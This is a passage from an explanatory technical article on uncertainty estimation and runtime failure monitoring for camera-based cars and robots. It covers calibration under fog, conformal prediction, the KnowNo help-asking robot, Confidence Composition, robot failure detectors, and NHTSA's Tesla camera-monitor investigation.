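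The networks in that study are small by today's standards, but recent tests have largely given similar results. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new type of hospital scanner. Ensembles improved calibration both with and without shift. Classifiers built on foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data, were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. For single networks, including a few unrelated pictures of textures when fitting the correction helped. But better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration in normal conditions. This is to be expected when a single correction is used in both, as with the fixed factor in the lane example.

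*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, found that temperature scaling did not improve calibration in heavy cloud, because engineers had fitted the scaling constant to clear images. In one test, the calibration error was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Adding a Gaussian process on top of the network roughly halved the overconfidence in heavy cloud, with similar accuracy.

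*GroupEnsemble* (2026) reports the test that most closely matches the car in fog, using street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset with and without simulated fog. The first two columns of numbers give the calibration error of the detections, where 0 is ideal.

| Method | Normal scenes | Foggy scenes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.9 | 14.6 | 18.4 ms |
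| Deep ensemble | 9.8 | 12.1 | 53.4 ms |

In fog, the ensemble's calibration was about as good as the single network's in normal scenes. The ensemble takes five times as long to run as the single network, although at 25 metres per second the extra delay adds only about 1 metre of travel. Fog still reduced the ensemble's detection accuracy from 38.8 to 26.4 on the benchmark's scale, slightly more than the single network's drop from 37.8 to 26.1. The ensemble gave its detections more suitable probabilities than the single network did, but it did not find many more vehicles.

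These calibration errors also cover only the objects that a detector reports. If the detector misses a lorry completely, it gives no probability to compare with the truth. A detector could therefore be well calibrated in fog and still miss most of the traffic.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes, then tested them in real bad weather. Detection performance fell by up to 63 per cent, with the largest drop at night. The YOLO detectors, a family of fast single-stage networks, had the lowest calibration error of the types tested. Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the conditions, but their clear and bad-weather images come from different datasets, so changes in cameras and roads may also have contributed. Their finding that bus detection declines most is uncertain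 for fog, because the fog test images contain only 23 buses.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

Splitting uncertainty into two terms would be useful if each term measured what its name suggests. A manufacturer could then tell where more training data would help and where another sensor would help.

For classifiers, uncertainty is usually measured in bits and split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. If five networks all report a 50 per cent chance that an object is a lorry, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If half the networks in a larger ensemble report 100 per cent and the other half report 0, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

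In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each of twelve methods, they ranked the images by each kind of uncertainty and compared the rankings. The correlations were between 0.78 and 0.99, so the two estimates carried nearly the same information. The two kinds of uncertainty are themselves somewhat correlated, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

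Part of the rest may come from how classifiers produce probabilities. A small change in a network's internal score can move a probability from 50 to 62 per cent, while the same change moves 99 per cent only to 99.4. Networks with slightly different scores will therefore disagree most on images where their probabilities are close to 50 per cent.

Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, found a milder problem on data for which they could calculate the true uncertainties. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated new outputs from random functions and noise of known types. The true aleatoric uncertainty had a correlation of 0.42 with the spread of functions that fitted the data. For most of the methods they tested, the correlation between the estimates of these two quantities was within about 0.15 of that figure, and for a deep ensemble it was slightly below it. Their tasks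 involved predicting numbers from tables, so the result does not overturn the one for photographs.

For a controller, their more important result is that every method's epistemic estimate corresponded better to the spread of plausible functions than to the network's full expected error, which also includes bias. In the fog example, this bias accounts for nearly all of the 20 metres.

Wizgall and colleagues also trained the methods on data about white wines and checked whether their uncertainty estimates rose for red wines. Many methods detected the red wines almost perfectly, but so did a simple measure of distance from the training data. When the researchers chose red and white wines equally far from the training data, the best method, a deep ensemble, scored 0.67 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The two methods with the best estimates on the main tasks scored about 0.54. A method that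 detects one kind of shift may therefore miss another.

Some researchers try to separate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by design. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of the network to predict the network's errors and a separate part to predict how ambiguous the labels are. This greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses a related design and reports that the epistemic estimate followed prediction errors while the aleatoric one did not. The approach needs data on ambiguity, such as labels from several people for the same example, and a part that learns to predict errors in clear weather may underestimate them in fog.

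*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) warns that estimates of epistemic uncertainty can vanish as networks grow. *Position* (2025) recommends starting from the task and choosing whichever estimator works for it, without insisting on labeling uncertainty as epistemic or aleatoric. That seems right for a moving car, which has to slow down for either kind. The distinction matters later, when engineers decide whether to add a sensor or collect more footage, but they can also test that choice directly by trying both.

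### Adding known conditions to the estimate

An ensemble's output depends only on the images and the weights. Engineers often know other things, for instance that fog makes detection unreliable, and they can include this knowledge in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables and their influences on one another, with a table of probabilities for each variable. It is not a neural network, despite the similar name.

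Suppose the car's detection is right 99 per cent of the time in clear air and 50 per cent in fog. If the car's instruments indicate a 20 per cent chance of fog, the network of variables gives

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.892

or about an 89 per cent chance that the detection is right. If fog is certain, the figure falls to 50 per cent, even if five neural networks agree.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, apply this idea to a car that parks itself. They begin with a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace the events that could cause it. For each event, they list relevant conditions such as fog, rain, lighting, the angle of the sun and the car's speed. These conditions become part of the ODD, and the chain of causes becomes the structure of a Bayesian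 network. Other parts of the network represent how well the training data covers the relevant scenarios and the object detector's uncertainty, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout. While the car drives, the software enters the observed weather into the network and calculates the probability that detection is working safely, along with a variance for that probability.

This estimate could fall in fog even if dropout showed no change, which addresses the main weakness of ensembles. But the estimate depends on someone having listed fog, on the car recognising it, and on the probabilities in the tables, which experts initially supply. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrate software for building such networks but do not report testing whether the resulting confidence predicts failures better than dropout alone.

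They also refine the limits of the ODD by fitting a decision tree to simulated drives, but some of the published rules look wrong. For a fast car in very heavy rain, one pair of rules puts visibility below about 2.6 kilometres inside the ODD and better visibility outside it, if the fog value is visibility in metres, as it is elsewhere in the paper. This may be an artifact of the simulated data, but an engineer can at least notice it by reading the rules.

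### A margin from past errors

Conformal prediction takes the network as it is and derives a margin from its past errors. An engineer collects 99 images that played no part in training, compares the network's estimate with the true gap in each, and sorts the errors by size. For a target of at most 10 per cent misses, the margin is error number

(99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90

counting from the smallest. If that error is 6 metres and the network's next estimate is 50 metres, the interval runs from 44 to 56 metres.

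If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 in order of size. There is therefore a 90 per cent chance that it is among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true gap. The errors need not follow a bell curve, and the result holds for any network, although a bad one gives a wide margin. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the 100 images were equally likely to arrive in any order.

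The 90 per cent is an average over possible sets of calibration images as well as over new images. With 99 calibration errors, the true coverage of a particular margin varies around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. More calibration data reduces this variation.

The guarantee also averages over conditions. Suppose the interval contains the true gap in 92 per cent of cases in clear weather and 52 per cent in fog, and fog makes up 5 per cent of cases. The overall coverage is

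0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.90

so the method meets its target, but almost half of the intervals in fog are wrong. The fog accounts for 5 per cent of the driving and 24 per cent of the misses.

Engineers can calculate a separate margin for each type of weather if the car can detect which type applies and they have enough calibration errors from each. A 90 per cent target requires at least nine errors per type, and with exactly nine, the margin is the largest of them. A set of 99 images of mixed weather would include only about five with fog, which is too few.

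Combining conformal prediction with an ensemble makes the margin vary from image to image. The engineers divide each past error by the standard deviation the ensemble reported and calibrate this ratio. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2.5, the margin is about 6 metres in the first ensemble example. In the fog example it is about 5 metres, so the interval runs from 55 to 65 metres, but the true gap is 40 metres. The coverage guarantee still holds on average if the calibration images contain fog in the right proportion, but the ensemble has made the interval narrower in the fog example, where it should be wider.

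### When the controller's actions affect the errors

A controller in use rarely meets the exchangeability condition. Because perception errors persist from frame to frame, 99 consecutive frames may contain little more information than one. The controller also affects which images come next. Suppose engineers calibrate the margin on footage from human drivers who stay 60 metres behind other vehicles. A controller that relies on this margin might follow at 35 metres, where spray from a lorry's wheels causes different errors. If the engineers recalibrate, the new margin changes the controller's following distance, which changes the errors again.

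*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for robots that plan several steps by treating a whole task as one calibration example. Separate tasks can be independent draws from the same source even though the steps within each task depend on one another. The guarantee is then about the share of tasks in which every step is right.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, does without exchangeability. It adjusts the margin after each prediction. Let a be the miss rate that the software uses to select the margin, starting at the target of 0.1. A typical update is

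new a = a + 0.01 × (0.1 − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the true gap was outside the interval and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers a by 0.009, which widens the margin, and a success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when there is one miss for every nine successes.

With these settings, the share of misses over T predictions differs from 10 per cent by at most 91/T, regardless of the weather or the car's behaviour. After 1,000 predictions, the limit is about 9 percentage points, and after 10,000 it is about 0.9. But the limit applies only to the average over all predictions, so the misses may all fall within the same few minutes of fog.

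The method also needs the true gap after each estimate. If fog caused a miss every time and the car received the true gap at once, *a* would fall below zero after 12 misses, and the method would then give an unlimited margin. At ten estimates a second, this takes 1.2 seconds, during which the car travels 30 metres. In practice, a car with only a camera may not get the true gap until it is much closer to the vehicle, if at all.

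Other versions correct for an expected shift beforehand and keep the margin fixed in use. Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proposed a weighted version in 2019. If fog makes up 5 per cent of the calibration images but 50 per cent of the driving, each foggy error gets a weight of ten and each clear one a weight of about half. Without the weights, coverage in the example above would fall to 72 per cent. The weighted version restores the 90 per cent average for the new mixture if the weights are right and the calibration data includes fog, though coverage in fog alone may still be lower.

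Engineers who do not know how conditions will change can choose a margin for the worst change within an assumed limit. If the probability of any event differs by at most 5 percentage points between calibration and use, a margin designed for 95 per cent coverage still covers at least 90 per cent of cases. But someone has to choose the 5-point limit. If every new image is foggy and no calibration image was, the probability of fog differs by 100 points, and only an interval that includes every possible gap is certain to work.

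### A robot that asks for help

Ren and colleagues' KnowNo system uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. A large language model plans the robot's actions from a written instruction and a description of the objects nearby. The model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The software then presents the five options to the model as a multiple-choice question and uses the model's probability for each answer as that answer's score.

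KnowNo does not need calibrated probabilities for the robot's options. Its developers collect example situations, label the right action in each, and use conformal prediction to set a probability threshold from these examples. When the robot is running, KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above the threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if there are several, it asks the person to choose.

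Suppose a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, and the threshold is 0.2. If the model scores the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If the person had named the plastic bowl and the scores were 0.90 and 0.04, only the plastic bowl would be above the threshold, and the robot would act without asking. If the options above the threshold include the right action in 85 per cent of cases and the person always answers correctly, the robot selects the right action in at least 85 per cent of cases.

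The researchers used 400 calibration examples, which took about 1.5 hours to label for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. They set a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee holds with 99 per cent confidence for the particular examples collected. In simulations with ambiguous instructions, such as a request to move "a few" blocks, KnowNo came closest overall of the methods compared to the 85 per cent target.

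In one test, a real robot arm had to sort three toy food items by a person's preferences, only some of which were given to the model. The target success rate was 75 per cent. Simple Set, the main comparison, adds options from highest to lowest raw model probability until their total reaches a chosen level. The researchers tuned that level to match KnowNo's planning success and ran each method 50 times.

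| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a request for help | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo nearly doubled the success rate compared with no help, and it requested help less often than Simple Set. But it still needed a person's help in more than nine trials out of ten, so much of the reliability came from the person. In another task, KnowNo still met its planning target with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters regardless of their content. It did so by requesting help 86 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent with the original model.

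In that other task, set in an office kitchen, the target was 85 per cent. The robot chose a right plan in 87 per cent of trials but completed the task in only 76 per cent. Ren and colleagues assume that the text describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover errors in perception and movement, though they suggest including these in future versions. A robot whose camera mistook a metal bowl for a plastic one could be left with a single option and act on it without asking.

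### Uncertainty about an estimate and the risk of acting on it

The danger posed by an uncertain estimate depends on the estimate itself as well as the size of the uncertainty. At 25 metres per second on a dry road, the car needs about 65 metres to stop. Suppose it estimates the gap to a stationary vehicle at 200 metres, with a standard deviation of 30 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the gap is shorter than 65 metres is about 3 in a million. With an estimate of 68 metres and a standard deviation of 2.4 metres, the chance is about 11 per cent. If the car were programmed to brake whenever the standard deviation exceeded 10 metres, it would brake in the first case but not in the second.

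Risk also depends on the harm that an error would cause. If the car underestimates the gap by 10 metres, it brakes slightly early, while an overestimate of the same size can lead to a collision, even though both errors contribute equally to the variance. With the penalties used earlier, 5 units for slowing down and 1,000 for a collision, an 11 per cent chance of hitting the vehicle carries an average penalty of 110 units, so the car should already be braking.

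KnowNo's guarantee also counts all failures equally, regardless of the harm they cause. A robot may be left with two options because it cannot tell whether a person wants Coke or Sprite, or which bowl to put in the microwave. Choosing the wrong bowl may start a fire, but it counts as one failure, just like bringing the wrong drink. Ren and colleagues extend the method to cases where several actions are acceptable, which avoids some unnecessary questions. To give more weight to dangerous mistakes, engineers would have to set a stricter target for dangerous actions or calibrate the method to limit expected harm instead of the share of failures. The same applies to any threshold that makes a car slow down or switch to its backup controller.

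## How can a running system tell that its assumptions have failed?

A runtime monitor can check for problems at four points in the control loop. In the car with the forward camera, it could check the operating conditions, for example by comparing a visibility reading with the limit in the car's ODD. It could check whether the image is unusual, for example because it has lower contrast than nearly all of the training footage. It could compare the signals inside the network with those that usually accompany correct detections. Or it could check the system's behaviour. If a lorry appears in one frame, vanishes in the next and returns in the one after, the perception is probably at fault.

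Checks on conditions and images can run before the network does, while checks on internal signals and behaviour can run only after the network has started processing the image, but can catch a mistake on an image that looks ordinary. Dario and colleagues put internal signals and behaviour in one category because both come from the network itself. They built a monitor for each of their three categories and tested the monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

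### Three monitors for a runway detector

The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angle with permitted ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway. The image monitor measured brightness, colour saturation, the number of edges and the variety of pixel values, and rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training set. The internal monitor used the values in the network's last layer before the output. During training, it enclosed the values from correct detections in a set of boxes, and in use it rejected any detection whose values fell outside them.

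The network made a mistake on 20.2 per cent of the 2,212 synthetic test images, which showed runways that were not in the training data. In the table below, the first two columns of numbers are shares of all the test images, and the last is calculated from those two.

| Monitor | Mistakes rejected | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
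| Image | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, since the combination catches nearly as many mistakes as the three do separately. The last column supports a less favourable reading. About 20 per cent of the images contain a mistake, so a monitor that rejected images at random would score 20 per cent there, and the ODD and image monitors score barely higher. Rejecting as many images as the combination does, but at random, would catch mistakes in 8.2 per cent of all images, compared with 9.7 per cent for the combination. The network is still wrong on about 18 per cent of the images that all three monitors accept.

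The comparison slightly undervalues the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the aircraft within the limits its designers set, whether or not the network makes an error. But an engineer who mainly wants fewer perception errors would benefit most from the internal monitor, at least in these conditions.

Fog reverses the monitors' ranking. The stated ODD excluded fog, but the dataset had no weather records, so the ODD monitor could not check for it. Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to the images and tested the other two monitors. In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29.3 per cent of images. The image monitor rejected about 95 per cent of all images, leaving undetected mistakes in only 1.2 per cent. However, the network had handled most of the rejected images correctly. The internal monitor caught only about a quarter of the mistakes. In the lightest fog, the image monitor rejected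 40 per cent of images and did no better than chance at picking out the mistakes.

The internal monitor did even worse on images with heavy random noise. The network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of them, and the internal monitor caught about 6 per cent of these mistakes, probably because the noise had distorted the internal signals as well as the output. The image monitor rejected all of these images. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out unusual images first and using the internal monitor on the rest. They acknowledge that their monitors reject too many good results for a safety-critical system.

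### Confidence Composition

An unusual image may be harmless, and none of these monitors has a stated connection to a crash. Confidence Composition, a method from Ruchkin and colleagues, provides one by monitoring the assumptions of a safety proof.

The method starts with verification. A program computes every state the machine could reach under its neural network's control, given limits on its starting state, dynamics and sensor errors, and checks that none is unsafe. The engineers divide the possible starting states and parameters into small boxes and verify each box separately. The boxes that pass make up the assumption under which the machine is safe. They then split this assumption into parts that a monitor can check, and join the parts with "and" or "or". For instance, if either of two redundant sensors is enough for safety, "or" joins the assumptions about them.

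Next, the engineers build a monitor for each part, which outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that the assumption holds. These raw confidences are often wrong, so the engineers correct them with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of the confidence by one constant and adds another. Suppose a monitor tends to output 90 per cent when its assumption holds only 75 per cent of the time. Halving the log-odds corrects the error, because it changes the odds from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1. Correcting a monitor requires only that monitor's own recordings, so separate teams can develop the monitors.

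Finally, a formula combines the confidences. If safety requires both of two assumptions, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest formula multiplies them to give 0.72. Ruchkin and colleagues also tried a weighted average, which can be too high. If one assumption certainly holds and the other certainly does not, the proof does not apply and the product is 0, but an average with equal weights is 0.5.

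The tests used two simulated machines. In the mountain car, a standard exercise, an underpowered car has to drive up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the opposite one. The car counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. The other machine is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. It counts as safe at a given moment if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. In a third of its runs, on average, a fin jammed and limited how sharply the vehicle could turn.

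In both cases, a state monitor estimated whether the proof had succeeded for the machine's state. For the car, this state included both its starting position and the errors of its sensors. A model monitor checked whether the last few readings were consistent with the assumed dynamics, so it could detect a steeper hill or a jammed fin. The table shows how well each monitor's confidence predicted safety. A calibration error of 0 is ideal. The ranking score is the chance that a safe moment receives higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5.

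| Monitor | Car: calibration error | Car: ranking score | Underwater vehicle: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.80 |
| Model | 0.241 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.82 |

Multiplying the confidences clearly helped with the car, but for the underwater vehicle the product was hardly better than the state monitor alone. A logistic regression fitted to recordings of both monitors together reduced the underwater vehicle's calibration error to 0.079, but engineers who use it give up developing the monitors separately.

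### What the bounds require

Ruchkin and colleagues also prove limits on the error of the combined confidence. Let e₁ and e₂ be the largest calibration errors of two monitors at any confidence level, and V₁ and V₂ the variances of their outputs. The average calibration error of the product, as an estimate of whether both assumptions hold, is then at most the larger of 4e₁e₂ and

√(V₁V₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂

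With errors of 0.05 and variances of 0.04, the limit is about 0.14. The monitors in the experiments were much less accurate. For the car, the largest errors were 0.157 and 0.322, so the limit is above 0.53, but the measured error was 0.087. For the underwater vehicle, the limit is above 0.85 and the measured error was 0.109. The formula therefore guarantees very little in either experiment, and the evidence for the method comes from the measurements.

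Limiting how far the confidence can differ from the actual chance of safety requires two more conditions. The model has to cover most of the ways the real machine can behave safely, and breaking the assumptions has to make failure likely. Otherwise the confidence could fall while the machine remained safe. In the experiments, when the assumptions failed, the car had an 18 per cent chance of remaining safe and the underwater vehicle had a 6 per cent chance. Limiting overconfidence alone does not require these conditions. Because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, a confidence no higher than the chance that they hold is also no higher than the chance of safety.

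The proofs also assume that, at a given combined confidence, knowing whether one assumption holds gives no information about the other. Ruchkin and colleagues call this cautious unless the assumptions share a cause of failure, but a shared cause can also make the product of the two confidences too low. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of fog, which breaks both assumptions, and nothing else breaks either. Both assumptions then hold with a probability of 90 per cent, but multiplying their individual probabilities gives 81 per cent. The greater danger is that fog makes both monitors report confidences that are too high.

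Engineers can penalise overconfidence more heavily during calibration. This removed the product's overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but made almost no difference for the car. The car's model monitor gave more cautious estimates on average, but less cautious ones when its confidence was above 90 per cent, where caution matters most. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a confidence as an early warning rather than as the final assessment of safety.

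### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate monitor can give mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose there is fog in 1 per cent of the car's driving minutes. A fog monitor gives an alarm in 95 per cent of foggy minutes and in 2 per cent of clear ones. In 10,000 minutes of driving, it gives

0.95 × 100 = 95 correct alarms

0.02 × 9,900 = 198 false alarms

so only 95 of the 293 alarms, about 32 per cent, are correct. In clear weather, there is a false alarm every 50 minutes on average, and a driver who gets two or three on a long journey may stop paying attention to them.

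Catching every foggy minute would raise the share of correct alarms only to 34 per cent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.2 per cent would raise it to 83 per cent. The share also depends on how common fog is. In a valley with fog in 20 per cent of minutes, 92 per cent of the original monitor's alarms would be correct. A manufacturer that tests its monitor mainly in foggy places will therefore overestimate how often the alarms are correct elsewhere.

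Requiring alarms in two consecutive minutes is another way to cut false alarms. If the false alarms were independent, the share of correct alarms would rise to about 96 per cent. But low sun can cause false alarms for many minutes in a row, and then the second alarm adds little evidence. Waiting for it may also delay the car's response too long.

### The cost of a late alarm

Suppose a stationary lorry is 100 metres beyond the edge of a fog bank. The car enters the fog at 25 metres per second, its camera detects the lorry at 50 metres, and an alarm from the fog monitor makes it brake fully after the usual half second. If the car brakes as in the earlier figures, the result depends on how long the monitor takes to recognise the fog.

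| Time to recognise the fog | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 second | The car stops about 10 metres before the lorry |
| 1.5 seconds | The car hits the lorry at 5 metres per second |
| 2 seconds or more | The car hits the lorry at about 13 metres per second |

After 2 seconds the car is close enough for the camera to detect the lorry anyway, so a later alarm does not help. Knowing that a monitor detects fog in 95 per cent of foggy minutes is not enough to tell whether its alarms come in time, because an alarm after 1 second and an alarm after 50 seconds both count as successes. A useful test must also record the delay.

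Most ways to reduce false alarms delay detection, because the monitor has to collect more evidence first. The choice of threshold also depends on how the car responds to an alarm, since a false alarm does more harm if it triggers full braking.

### Monitors that check continuously

Repeating a check produces more false alarms. If the car runs a statistical test ten times a second, and each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, it will give about six false alarms a minute. A monitor for continuous use needs a limit on false alarms that holds over a whole drive, whenever someone looks at the result. Statisticians call such a limit anytime-valid.

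One way to get it resembles a bet against the assumption. Take the conformal margin from the previous section, which should miss the true gap in at most 10 per cent of cases. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 2.8 after every miss and by 0.8 after every success. If the chance of a miss really is 10 per cent, whatever has happened so far, the average factor is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

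so the score has no tendency to grow on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a score ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the process runs. The monitor can therefore give an alarm at 100 and have at most a 1 per cent chance of ever giving a false one. Starting from 1, five misses in a row are enough.

The score shrinks during normal driving, which makes the monitor slower to raise an alarm. After 100 predictions with exactly 10 misses, the score has fallen to about 0.00006, and an alarm then takes 14 misses in a row. After a whole morning of clear weather it would take thousands. Engineers can prevent this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The monitor will then eventually give a false alarm, but Jaehyeok Shin, Aaditya Ramdas and Alessandro Rinaldo showed in *E-detectors* (2022) that the average number of predictions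 before a false alarm is at least as large as the threshold. At ten predictions a second, a threshold of 360,000 therefore guarantees an average of at least ten hours before a false alarm. Thirteen misses in a row would reach that threshold, which takes 1.3 seconds, or about 33 metres of travel.

This calculation assumes that the chance of a miss stays at or below 10 per cent regardless of earlier results, and perception errors that persist from frame to frame violate that assumption. A single lorry in an odd colour could cause an otherwise reliable system to miss thirteen times in a row. Counting each lorry only once would fix this but would greatly slow the monitor.

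The monitor also needs the true gap, which may become available too late or never. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2021), use such sequential tests to raise an alarm only when a model's error rises beyond a tolerated amount, so harmless changes in the data do not trigger it. The tests need the correct answers to make that distinction. A similar test could run on image contrast, which the car can always measure, but it would also react to harmless changes.

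### Failure detectors for robot policies

Robot arms are easier to study because each attempt at a task has a clear end and a known result. Direct policies often produce no estimate that a monitor could check, so recent detectors must use other signals.

FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues presented in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), needs no examples of failure. It reduces each step to a single score, such as how unfamiliar the robot's observation is, and uses conformal prediction on successful attempts to set a threshold for each step. Together, the thresholds form a band that covers the whole attempt. At a 5 per cent setting, about 5 per cent of successful attempts should trigger an alarm at some point, provided new attempts come from the same source as those used to set the thresholds. As with unusual images, the method can be wrong because a robot may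 succeed in an unfamiliar way or fail in a familiar one.

SAFE (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a small failure detector on a vision-language-action model's internal features from both successful and failed attempts, and tests it on tasks outside the detector's training data. Other researchers use a separate vision-language model to judge from the robot's images whether the task is going well. This second model does not share the policy's weights, though it may depend on the same camera.

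Mahato and Ren tested a simple detector on OpenVLA in their experiments with a black rectangle over part of each image. They recorded the signals at one layer of the network at every step and fitted a logistic regression to recognise the last 15 steps before a failure. At the best of the three layers they tried, a step from this window received a higher score than a step from outside it 97 per cent of the time (an AUROC of 0.972). For comparison, they also tried to detect coming failures by jittering the image slightly and measuring how much the robot's chosen actions varied, which did no better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.496).

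Even with a score of 0.972, most warnings can be false, because the steps before a failure are rare, as fog is. If, for example, 3 per cent of steps were in the window before a failure, and a threshold caught 90 per cent of them along with 5 per cent of the others, only 36 per cent of the steps above the threshold would be in the window. Mahato and Ren's second measure, which averages the share of correct warnings over different thresholds, was only 0.352.

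Mahato and Ren also counted warnings in attempts with unaltered images. The best detector gave 3.32 separate warnings per attempt, and the other versions gave up to 6.05. Some of these warnings may have been correct, because OpenVLA often failed with unaltered images too. But a robot that stopped to ask for help at each warning would interrupt its work more than three times per attempt. The threshold explains much of this, because it was set so that 95 per cent of steps stay below it. That limits the share of steps above the threshold but not the share of attempts with a warning. Mahato and Ren also counted the warnings on the same attempts they had used to set the threshold.

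The detection score may be too high. The attempts used for fitting and testing shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the detector may have learned to recognise particular attempts. When Mahato and Ren applied it without refitting to images shifted sideways or up and down, the score fell to 0.689. Simple rules, such as too little progress over 25 steps, set the time of each failure, and nobody checked these times by hand. The experiment shows that OpenVLA's internal signals carry some information about an approaching failure, and Mahato and Ren claim no more than that. They did not test whether a warning comes early enough to prevent the failure.

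### Does a monitor need its own sensors?

All the monitors in the robot experiments depended on the policy's own camera or network. Traditional safety engineering favours keeping a monitor separate from the system it checks, because a fault that disables both goes unnoticed.

Suppose the car's perception fails in 1 of every 1,000 minutes, and its monitor misses 5 per cent of the failures. If the two fail independently, an undetected failure occurs once in 20,000 minutes. But if half of all perception failures have a cause that always disables the monitor too, such as fog on a shared camera, and the monitor still misses 5 per cent of the rest, an undetected failure occurs about once in 1,900 minutes. Tests in clear weather would not reveal the difference. A monitor with its own simple sensor does not depend on the shared camera, and it is easier to verify than a neural network.

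The opposing argument is that the monitor would then perceive the road less accurately than the system it checks, because a manufacturer puts its best sensors and most of its development effort into the main perception system. A cheap separate radar might report a bridge overhead as an obstacle, and the car would brake even though its main system had identified the bridge correctly. If engineers improve the monitor until this stops happening, they have built a second perception system that is just as hard to verify.

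*Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) describes a design in which a conventional monitor checks the car's actions against the main system's own model of the world, and engineers concentrate on making sure that the model is accurate. The system uses the model to predict its next sensor readings and compares them with the actual readings. A small difference means that the world is developing as expected. If the difference is large, which the paper calls a surprise, the system has to find out whether a sensor is wrong or something has really changed, for instance because a pedestrian has stepped into the road.

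Comparing each image with a prediction from the previous one uses the best information in the car, and it can detect when a lorry vanishes between frames. Slowly thickening fog is harder to detect. If each image is only slightly greyer than the last, every prediction will be nearly right, and the system may never flag a problem. It would need a fixed reference, such as the distance at which it normally detects lane markings.

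The landing study suggests that a monitor can gain some of the benefit of independence without another sensor. In heavy noise, the monitor that relied on the network's internal signals missed almost every mistake, while the one that measured simple properties of the same camera images rejected them all. However, the second monitor also rejected many good images. Although it was independent of the network, it still relied on the camera, so it could not have worked if the camera had frozen on an old picture of a clear road.

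A separate sensor can also be useful without a complete view of the road if it only has to check the main system's range. If a radar repeatedly finds vehicles at 100 metres that the camera detects only at 50, the camera's range has probably dropped. The radar doesn't have to identify whether any particular echo is a bridge. There seems to be a strong case for adding an independent sensor of this kind to a camera-only car, because fog is common, easy to foresee and can impair all the cameras at once.

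### The Tesla investigation

The US road safety agency NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving concerns a monitor that depends on the same cameras as the system it monitors. Tesla introduced this degradation detection system when it began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA's preliminary evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. In the nine crashes described in the first section, which happened in glare, dust and similar conditions, alerts came late or not at all.

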